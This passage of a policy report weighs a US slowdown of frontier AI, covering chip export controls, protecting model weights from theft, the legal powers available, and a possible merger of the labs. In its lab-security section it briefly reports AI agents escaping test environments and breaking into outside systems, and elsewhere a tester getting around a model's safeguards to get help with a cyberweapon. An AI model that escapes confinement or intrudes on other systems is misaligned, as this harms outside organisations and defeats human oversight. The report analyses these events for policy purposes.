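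### Do the controls make a deal with China more likely?

Anthropic believes the United States will have the best chance of engaging China on AI safety when the United States is far ahead. Marsh is less sure, and opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. If the United States wants a deal and China is reluctant to negotiate, weakening China's position may persuade it to do so. If both already want a deal, export controls could make one less likely, because they make racing less risky for the United States and give its leaders less reason to compromise.

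Smuggling also makes an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would have to find chips that nobody has declared, and each side would worry that the other had a hidden data centre. Marsh therefore prefers to use the controls as an incentive. The United States would sell China chips whose location or use can be verified, while restricting the tools for making chips that can't be verified. The Chip Security Act would create some of the necessary technology, but the AI Overwatch Act would keep the best chips out of China even if they included it. Marsh's approach would leave inspectors with fewer unknown chips to find, but it would also give Chinese labs more compute in the meantime, which would shorten the lead if no deal followed.

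## Can American labs keep their models and methods from being stolen?

Chip controls make it harder for China to train a frontier model, but they don't prevent China from stealing one. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, the gap between the two countries' models would disappear that day, and the United States would have no lead left to spend on safety. The theft would do the most damage during a pause. Labs working at full speed would soon build something better than the stolen model, but if they were paused, each month of Chinese research would put China further ahead.

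Parrack calls such a lead "functionally illusory". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, similarly warned five American AI companies in letters at the end of September 2026 that China could wipe out the American lead with one click, according to Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

The United States would still have far more chips after a theft, and if Parrack is right about how much chips speed up research, its labs could pull ahead again. But to do that they would have to work at more than about half speed, which rules out a full pause.

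### Weights and ideas

The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how labs could protect their weights, which are the product of a lab's spending on chips, data and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The files take up terabytes, so a lab has a good chance of noticing someone copying them out. Labs can also reduce the risk of theft by having most staff use a model through software that never gives them the file.

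Research ideas are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that these ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Many staff need to know them, and some of the most valuable are very short. The attention mechanism behind today's language models, for example, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The experts consulted for the report worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party.

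Stolen ideas are less useful at first than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to turn them into a model. But they can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, gaining seven months of American methods would help a Chinese lab as much as having 1.8 times the compute. Under IFP's rule, this would shorten the American lead by about three months. A complete theft of ideas would therefore eliminate much of the lead, while a theft of weights would eliminate all of the lead in models.

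### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed just over 30 experts from labs, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on which attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Size of one operation, at most | Examples of added measures |
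|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Restricted software for using weights, insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
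| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Even the higher security levels are designed to stop only most attacks, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. If a lab's defences stop 95% of attempts and a rival makes 20 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A slowdown of one to three years would give a rival plenty of time to keep trying.

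The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first version of a standard for AI data centres, though labs may not be able to meet it.

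### Where do the labs stand?

Labs do not publish their security levels, so the evidence is indirect. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, which would fail SL2. The speaker expected labs to move the weights into data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take the basic precautions for protecting ideas.

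Harris and Harris (2025) give the most detailed criticism in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The brothers spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former hackers for foreign governments, and toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers. They found that most American labs had improved their security since 2024, but not enough to keep out China. One security expert who often works with the labs told them that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years. A lab that began in April 2025 would have reached it between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest.

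Parrack wrote in October 2026 that labs were still not on track to withstand attacks by a state, but he relied on RAND's 2024 report. Nothing public shows that any lab has reached SL4. His essay also reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments that summer and broke into outside systems, and that the company has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Labs may guard their weights better than their test environments, but an AI agent with the wrong aims could be an insider threat that RAND's categories of human attackers don't cover well.

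### Known and alleged thefts

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

State theft of weights is much less certain. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models, and one researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying. Alper reports that few cases of weight theft are publicly known. Both accounts could be right, since national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of never became public. But if China regularly got the best American weights, its labs would have little reason to release models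 that are months behind. The Chinese government could be keeping stolen models for its own use, but the insiders' claims still need better evidence.

Attempts to steal other secrets are better documented. Harris and Harris report that a former Google engineer, whom American authorities accused in March 2024, stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese companies. They also describe Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, and others who obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive data on its cloud servers. Help Net Security describes an advisory in which American agencies say the Chinese government probably knows about the distillation campaigns against American labs. Martindale notes that China rejects the distillation claims.

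### What protection against China would take

At SL5, a lab would keep its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve users. Those copies are harder to protect because customers need to reach the model over the internet. One defence is a hardware limit on outgoing data. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to get out, which gives guards time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and whether they would harm legitimate use. They agreed much more about confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, but in 2024 RAND judged that it was not ready for full-scale use.

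Labs would also have to trust their equipment. Most servers contain a small controller that monitors temperature and power, stays on when the server is off, and can read the software that starts the machine. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of these controllers, and that many power components come from China. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain from mine to installation. Moving production to the United States would take years, so labs could not meet that standard in time for a slowdown in the near future.

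The strictest measures for protecting research ideas apply to people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe security vetting, travel restrictions, a ban on remote work, and possibly living quarters on site. Labs would divide their most sensitive research into compartments, and nobody could work in more than one. A spy could then steal only part of a lab's knowledge, but researchers would find it much harder to combine ideas from different fields.

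The time this takes is easier to estimate than the cost. The expert who gave Harris and Harris the SL4 estimate said SL4 would need a "massive investment", and thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. A data centre can take well over a year to build. New gas plants to power it currently take five to seven years, or just over two if the government removes permitting and supply delays. AI chips may need new designs too.

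A rival that can't steal a model might try sabotage. A former special forces operator thought an attack costing less than $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre, and the centre's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. If the leading lab depended on that site, the United States could lose most of a seven-month lead. Harris and Harris say simple additions would block the cheapest version of the attack.

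### Does security have to come before the slowdown?

Parrack argues that pacing would give labs time to improve their security. But a slowdown is only safe if China can't steal the models in the meantime, so the government would need that security in place before the slowdown began.

The available lead could also run out before American labs reach SL4, which would take 18 months on the optimistic estimate. If Chinese labs' progress is independent of American work, they would catch up with half-speed American labs in 14 months. If half of their speed depends on American work, they would need 28 months. That is long enough for American labs to reach SL4, but they would be vulnerable for most of that time.

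Starting the security work first would avoid this problem, and most of it doesn't require a slowdown. A lab starting at the end of 2026 could reach SL4 in mid to late 2028. That is close to Kokotajlo's median date for takeoff, the end of 2028, so a government might have to slow the labs before they reached SL4. It could at least require the quick measures immediately, such as removing weights from laptops and reducing the number of people with access.

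Weak security is also a reason not to race. A lab racing at full speed creates more powerful models for China to steal, and Harris and Harris think China might take what it needs just before an American lab reaches superintelligence. A slowdown would limit how dangerous a stolen model could be, and it could also remove a reason to neglect security. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders feared falling behind more than being punished for poor security. If the government slowed every lab and set the same security rules for all of them, a careful lab would lose less ground to a careless one.

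### What Harris and Harris propose

Harris and Harris want the government to back a secure American superintelligence project, though they leave open whether it should own the labs or contract with them. Intelligence agencies would help design the data centres and chips from the beginning. Former special operators would attack the designs to find weaknesses, starting with prototypes as small as a single chip. The government would also move production of critical parts to the United States, pay for a secure replacement for the Taiwanese controllers, and exempt new sites from environmental rules that delay construction.

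This is a plan for winning the race, so it only partly fits Plan B. Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may be uncontrollable, and they want the project to consider this when deciding what to build. But they also insist on speed and want the project to disrupt similar projects abroad. A government could adopt their security measures without the rest, although the new power plants and data centres would make it easier to speed up later.

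Much of their evidence comes from anonymous sources, and they have blacked out many technical details, so outsiders can't check their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. Their estimates of construction times are easier to compare with other projects. They accept that no defence is perfect, and hope to make attacks traceable so the United States can threaten retaliation. The threat might deter sabotage, but retaliation can't recover weights China has already copied.

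### What tighter security costs

Strict security slows research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two highest levels for protecting ideas would change how whole organisations work. During a slowdown, some of this delay is welcome because capability research is supposed to slow anyway. But safety researchers need access to the same models and ideas, so the restrictions would slow them too. A government would have to give safety researchers priority access, or the extra months would produce less safety work than expected.

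Tighter security would also make outside scrutiny harder. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have employee-like access to labs, while some of RAND's experts want at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. Restricted software could let evaluators test a model without being able to copy it. Secrecy about research is a harder problem, because other scientists can't check safety results that a lab doesn't publish. But publishing safety methods can help rivals. Training models on human feedback made them both better aligned and much more useful, so a rival that learned the method early would have gained both benefits. Secrecy can also hide abuses of power. Harris and Harris heard that labs were trying to crack down on researchers they suspected of talking to the government.

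The third drawback is the burden on foreign-born staff. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese government pressures people with family or financial ties to China. American citizens can have such ties too, so a ban based on nationality would miss some of the risk while excluding many people who pose none. Experienced researchers who were excluded could also take what they know to Chinese labs.

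Some supporters of a unilateral slowdown would combine tighter security with more skilled immigration. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. The government could use this rule to require a licence and a background check before people from certain countries work on frontier AI. It would also offer more permanent visas to skilled workers, especially from China. By one rough estimate, American universities produce about 38,000 Chinese science and engineering graduates a year, while the main employment visa categories have room for only about 8,400 Chinese immigrants. Immigrants without a licence could work in neighbouring fields, which would free other staff for frontier research and keep the immigrants' skills out of Chinese labs.

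Admitting more talented immigrants could speed up American AI when the slowdown ended, or even before it began, but the effect on espionage is harder to predict. If every immigrant had the same small chance of becoming a spy, more immigration would mean more spies. But if Chinese intelligence already has more potential recruits than it can manage, additional immigrants would make little difference.

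## What legal powers could make American labs slow down?

No federal statute expressly lets the president limit AI research. A president who wanted to carry out Plan B could ask Congress for that power or use an older law written for another purpose and defend that use in court. The Commerce Department took the second route on a smaller scale in June 2026, when it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic took both offline within hours.

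Some of the candidate laws only let the government demand information, but a slowdown requires an order that cuts research compute or stops a training run.

| Power | Demand reports | Stop a model's release | Cut research compute | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Doubtful | Arguable | Days |
| Emergency economic powers | On foreign transactions | Doubtful | Only by blocking new chips from abroad | Same day |
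| Export controls | On exports | Yes in practice, though the law is unclear | Only by excluding foreign staff | Hours |
| Procurement exclusions | From contractors | No | Only as a condition of government business | Days to weeks |
| Invention secrecy | No | No | No | After a patent application |
| New licensing law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Months to pass, then days |

### The Defense Production Act

The existing power closest to a slowdown order is in the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 101 lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. The Commerce Department's regulations describe allocation orders that make a company reduce production or divert its facilities to another use. Commerce could send such orders to the labs within days. Anyone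 who wilfully disobeyed would risk a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and although the fine is trivial for a frontier lab, its executives would take the prison term seriously.

An order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) telling labs to do less research would be most vulnerable in court because of its purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists recent uses of the DPA, including the response to COVID-19, clean energy, and domestic mineral production. Presidents have mostly used the law to increase supply, and this order would use it to reduce research. The government would have a better case if it could name defence work that needed the compute.

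The legal case for using section 705 is stronger. It lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act that made developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Marsh thinks the government could probably use section 705 to create a registry of the AI chips in the United States, with their locations and owners. The government would need something similar before a slowdown, because it can't enforce a cap on compute without knowing how much each lab has. Marsh also suggests using the Act's provision for a reserve of outside executives to bring AI experts into government.

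Section 708 could help labs that want to slow down together. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the government's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. This would address Amodei's worry about antitrust law, but an agreement couldn't bind a lab that refused to join.

Most of the Act is temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. A defence law then extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding law, would move the date to 11 December. Trump signed the final law on 2 September, and it extends a broad range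 of authorities, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Act's main powers therefore almost certainly expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again.

During a lapse in the DPA, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, although Haynes Boone, a law firm, thinks they can arguably place new orders under existing ones. The labs would argue that an allocation order ended with the DPA, because it is a command rather than a contract. A pending bill would extend the DPA by five years, but Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) says Congress could pass a short funding extension into January or March 2027 that also extends expiring programmes. A one-year slowdown under the DPA might therefore need Congress's consent partway through.

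### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies when the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then investigate, regulate or block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and these measures can take effect the same day.

An American company training a model in Texas on its own chips doesn't fit this description well. Foreigners have invested in some labs, but a court would probably not treat every training run as a foreign transaction. The president would have a better case for blocking imports of new chips, which mostly come from TSMC in Taiwan. Blocking imports would slow the growth of labs' compute but not reduce it, because they would keep the chips they already had.

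IEEPA's Berman Amendment bars the president from using the Act to control "informational materials", and federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers IEEPA an even weaker basis than export law for restricting access to AI models. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, although it lets the president "regulate" imports. The Act's text offers even less support for a power over domestic research.

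### Export controls and the suspension of Fable 5

The best test of export law came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), describes the effect as a global kill switch. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

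David Sacks said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and make it help with a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed this account, saying the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment. This one cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, even though the order covered foreigners from every country.

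The main legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. The "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing technology with foreign staff as an export, probably covers a foreign employee who can read the weights. But a customer receives only answers and never sees the weights or the source code. According to the Harvard essay, Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though programmers can reconstruct source code from it.

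The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests it considered the existing law too narrow. Commerce could have used its list of controlled technologies instead, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have added model weights to that list.

Commerce lifted the order in two stages. In late June it allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and Tech Policy Press reports that this covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any more, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted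 partners, so it could get some results by asking.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and planned to ask for an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under export law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Congress exempted export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so challengers have to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

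The larger problem for a slowdown is that export law restricts who gets a technology, so an all-American research team could have kept training a better model throughout those 18 days. Commerce could slow research by barring the labs' many foreign researchers from the models, but Rozenshtein warns that such a rule might exclude the people needed to fix the safety problem.

### Excluding a lab from government business

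Federal law lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts if an adversary might sabotage its products. A separate statute gives other agencies a similar power. Officials can demand information from contractors and make other suppliers stop using the excluded product in certain government work. These powers don't let officials control how an AI lab uses its own compute, so exclusion can pressure a lab only by threatening its revenue.

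In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the military be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply, then declared it a "supply chain risk", and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

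Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under the other statute, while it considered the case. Rozenshtein calls the attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk "legally dubious". In mid-June the company was still fighting the blacklisting in court.

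The case is relevant to a slowdown, even though the government was trying to get more use out of Claude, because a court will scrutinize an order more closely if it singles out a company the president dislikes. A rule that applies to every lab is legally safer.

The president could instead buy AI only from labs that limited their research. Congress has given him broad power to set contract terms that make procurement economical and efficient. But courts blocked Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors because they found it too weakly connected to that purpose, and a research cap would face the same objection. A lab with enough private customers could also give up government work.

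### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. These orders could keep a few research ideas from Chinese labs, but they wouldn't slow down the American lab, because the inventor may generally continue working on the invention.

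Labs can avoid secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for patents, and they already keep many of their best methods as trade secrets. An applicant who receives an order can claim compensation. A court challenge would be strongest if the government tried to extend the Act to research that nobody had tried to patent.

### A licensing law modelled on nuclear power

A new statute would be the strongest basis for a slowdown, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a precedent. It forbids anyone to operate a nuclear reactor without a licence and lets regulators inspect reactors. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, regulators can suspend licences for national security reasons and take back nuclear material, with compensation for the damage.

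An AI version might require a licence for any data centre above a certain size. The licence could cap the share of compute used for capability research, require reports on training runs, and let the regulator stop a run when a model reached a dangerous level. Marsh proposes that the government develop equipment that restricts a data centre to inference, so that it can run approved models but not train new ones. New data centres would have to be able to switch to inference-only operation quickly, and an agency would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

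Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process for doing so. Days before the June order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism. Clear standards would also help the government in court, because judges would not have to guess whether Congress meant to allow a slowdown.

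The secrecy rule is the part of the nuclear model most open to a constitutional challenge. The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information about nuclear weapons as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 a judge used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A similar law for AI research would cover far more people and ideas. Congress could avoid much of the constitutional problem by licensing data centres without restricting publications.

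Passing the law would take the most time. Senator Brien McMahon introduced the original atomic energy bill in December 1945, and Truman signed it more than seven months later, in August 1946. Labs would keep working at full speed during a similar debate about AI, so the debate would not use up the American lead, but takeoff might begin before it ended.

### The White House Accord, state laws and bills in Congress

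On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Congress did not pass it, and Trump's signature does not make it legally binding. It sets no penalties and gives no agency the power to enforce it.

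The Accord could still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, so it might act against a lab that advertised the promised safeguards but didn't have them. Because the case would be about false advertising, the remedy would not be a cap on research.

State laws mostly require disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, but neither law lets them ration compute or stop a training run to give the country more time.

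A state could try to pass such a law for data centres on its territory, but labs could move the work elsewhere. They would also argue that the law placed too great a burden on commerce between states. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, although only Congress or the courts can override them.

The federal bills are also a poor fit for Plan B. Besides the Remote Access Security Act, the main candidate is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Like any release delay, this would let a lab use the model internally while it waited.

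Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats. Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, so a slowdown law would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

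### How the courts might limit an order

The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the power. Lawyers most often use Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, in which he wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

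The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress let this power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who seized the labs' chips under what remains of the Act would probably be in Jackson's weakest category. A president who left the chips with the labs but redirected their use could cite section 101, which Congress has kept renewing.

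Recent rulings make it harder to find large powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Limiting the country's fastest-growing industry would surely qualify. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, which would weaken Commerce's case if it argued that a chatbot's answer is an export. The government could reply that judges should give the president more room on national security, where Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the rule about clear authorisation does not ordinarily apply. But the president lost the tariff case even though it involved a declared emergency.

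Free speech is a smaller obstacle to a compute cap than to a ban on publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Labs could claim the same protection for model weights, although the Supreme Court has not decided the question. A compute cap applies whatever the research is about, and courts usually uphold such a rule if it serves an important purpose unrelated to speech and burdens little more speech than necessary. An order not to publish weights, or not to answer certain questions, would face stricter review. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld on national security grounds a law that could ban TikTok, but Congress had made that decision.

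The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. This might make a slowdown expensive, but it would rarely stop one, because owners normally have to sue for money afterwards. How much the government owed would depend on the form of the order. If it moved the labs' chips into a government project, it would almost certainly have to pay. Labs that kept their chips and could still use them to serve customers would have a much weaker claim to compensation.

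Two cases support this distinction. During the Second World War the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more useful mining, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe, longer than a two-year slowdown would be, was not automatically a taking. A lab bankrupted by the order would still have a stronger claim to compensation than one that lost some profit.

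### A president halves research compute for a year

Suppose that Congress has renewed the DPA and the president orders every frontier lab to halve its research compute for a year. The order cites section 101 and finds that uncontrolled AI development threatens national defence. Parrack's figures imply that the labs would then progress at about 71% of full speed. Over the year they would lose three and a half months of progress, or half of a seven-month lead.

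On Tuesday the Commerce Department sends each lab its instructions, along with a section 705 demand for records of how it has used its chips. Commerce needs those records as a baseline to determine what counts as half. Some labs might relabel capability research as safety work or customer service, and inspectors would need weeks to check. But the labs would probably start to comply at once, as Anthropic did in June.

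Somebody sues by the end of the week. Perhaps only one lab objects, since several lab leaders have said that the pace should slow, but a cloud supplier or a customer might also sue, as Legion LegalTech did. The plaintiff asks for a temporary restraining order, which can last 14 days and which the judge can extend once. The plaintiff also asks for a preliminary injunction to block the president's order until the case ends.

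The injunction hearing would probably come within about three weeks. Judge Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the first judge in the steel case ruled three weeks after Truman's seizure. The judge would consider whether the lab will probably win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, how the harms to each side compare, and what the public interest requires. The lab would argue that it can never recover lost months of research. The government would answer that every American competitor has the same limit and that the danger to the public is much greater.

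The result would depend mostly on section 101. The lab would argue that the Act exists to supply the country's defences and that Congress never voted to ration AI research. If the order leaves chips idle, or lets labs choose what to do with them, the lab will probably win. The government would have a serious case if it assigned the freed compute to specific defence work, such as repairing software flaws in power grids and testing models for dangerous abilities. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Gan's results suggest that this version would also reduce risk more if much of the compute went to safety research.

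The demand for records would probably survive even if the cap did not, so the government would at least learn how much compute each lab had and what it was for.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people who are not part of the case, so a lab that sues might win an injunction that covers only itself. That could damage the plan almost as much as an injunction covering every lab, because the lab would return to full speed while its competitors remained under the cap, giving them a strong reason to sue as well.

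The government would appeal immediately and ask to keep the cap in force. Truman did this successfully in 1952 and kept control of the steel mills until the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after he had seized them. If the cap lasted as long, it would delay the labs by about 16 days.

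## Would merging the labs into one government project help?

If the government owned the labs, it could order its own managers to slow down without having to defend a compute cap against the labs in court. But a project with all the labs' compute could also reach superintelligence sooner, so whether merging them would help a slowdown depends largely on what the government wants.

### From common rules to public ownership

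| Form | What the government controls | What the labs keep | Does the domestic race end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared security rules | Minimum standards for protecting models and ideas | Ownership, research plans and compute | No |
| Contractor consortium | The goals and conditions of joint work | Ownership, staff and some separate research | Only in the work that the contracts cover |
| Pooled compute | Who uses the chips, and for what | Ownership and perhaps their customers | Mostly, if no lab keeps enough chips to compete |
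| Nationalised project | Everything, including the pace | At most a role as suppliers | Yes, though teams inside may still compete |

The United States has not moved far towards a single government project. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. The announcement, quoted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), says the force should ensure that America "continues to lead the World" but mentions no power over research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies have also committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI. That is less than 1% of the AI spending projected for five large American technology companies in 2026.

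Public ownership has support on both the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on certain AI companies, payable in stock. According to Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of Big Tech* (2026), the public fund receiving the shares would have voting rights and board seats. Trump has shown interest in a milder version, and Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* describes reports of preliminary talks about companies giving up shares voluntarily. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, government contracts and the allocation of compute.

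A small, non-voting stake in the AI labs would not let the government control how fast they move, and it could make a slowdown less attractive. Washington's 10% stake in Intel rose in value from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year, according to Dolan. If the Treasury held similar stakes in the labs, it would lose money by slowing them down.

Full nationalisation is more divisive. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes both government ownership and central management. Sam Altman has said that AGI might be better as a government project, but Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that he did not think this was very likely on the current path.

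### The case for one project

After a complete merger, no American competitor could overtake a project that stopped to run more tests. There would also be fewer teams that could make a fatal mistake. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of building a system they can't control. The chance that at least one does is 41%, compared with 10% for a single project that is equally careful. Real labs use similar methods and would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true difference is smaller.

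Stopping training would be simpler too. If a test revealed a new danger, a regulator supervising five labs would have to find out which had similar models and order each of those labs to stop. The head of a single project could halt every relevant training run the same afternoon.

The effect on security is harder to judge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, because the project would have more money for security and closer help from the government. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and spies might attack earlier, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to penetrate than several smaller ones. The government could also make every lab meet the same high security standard without merging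 them.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

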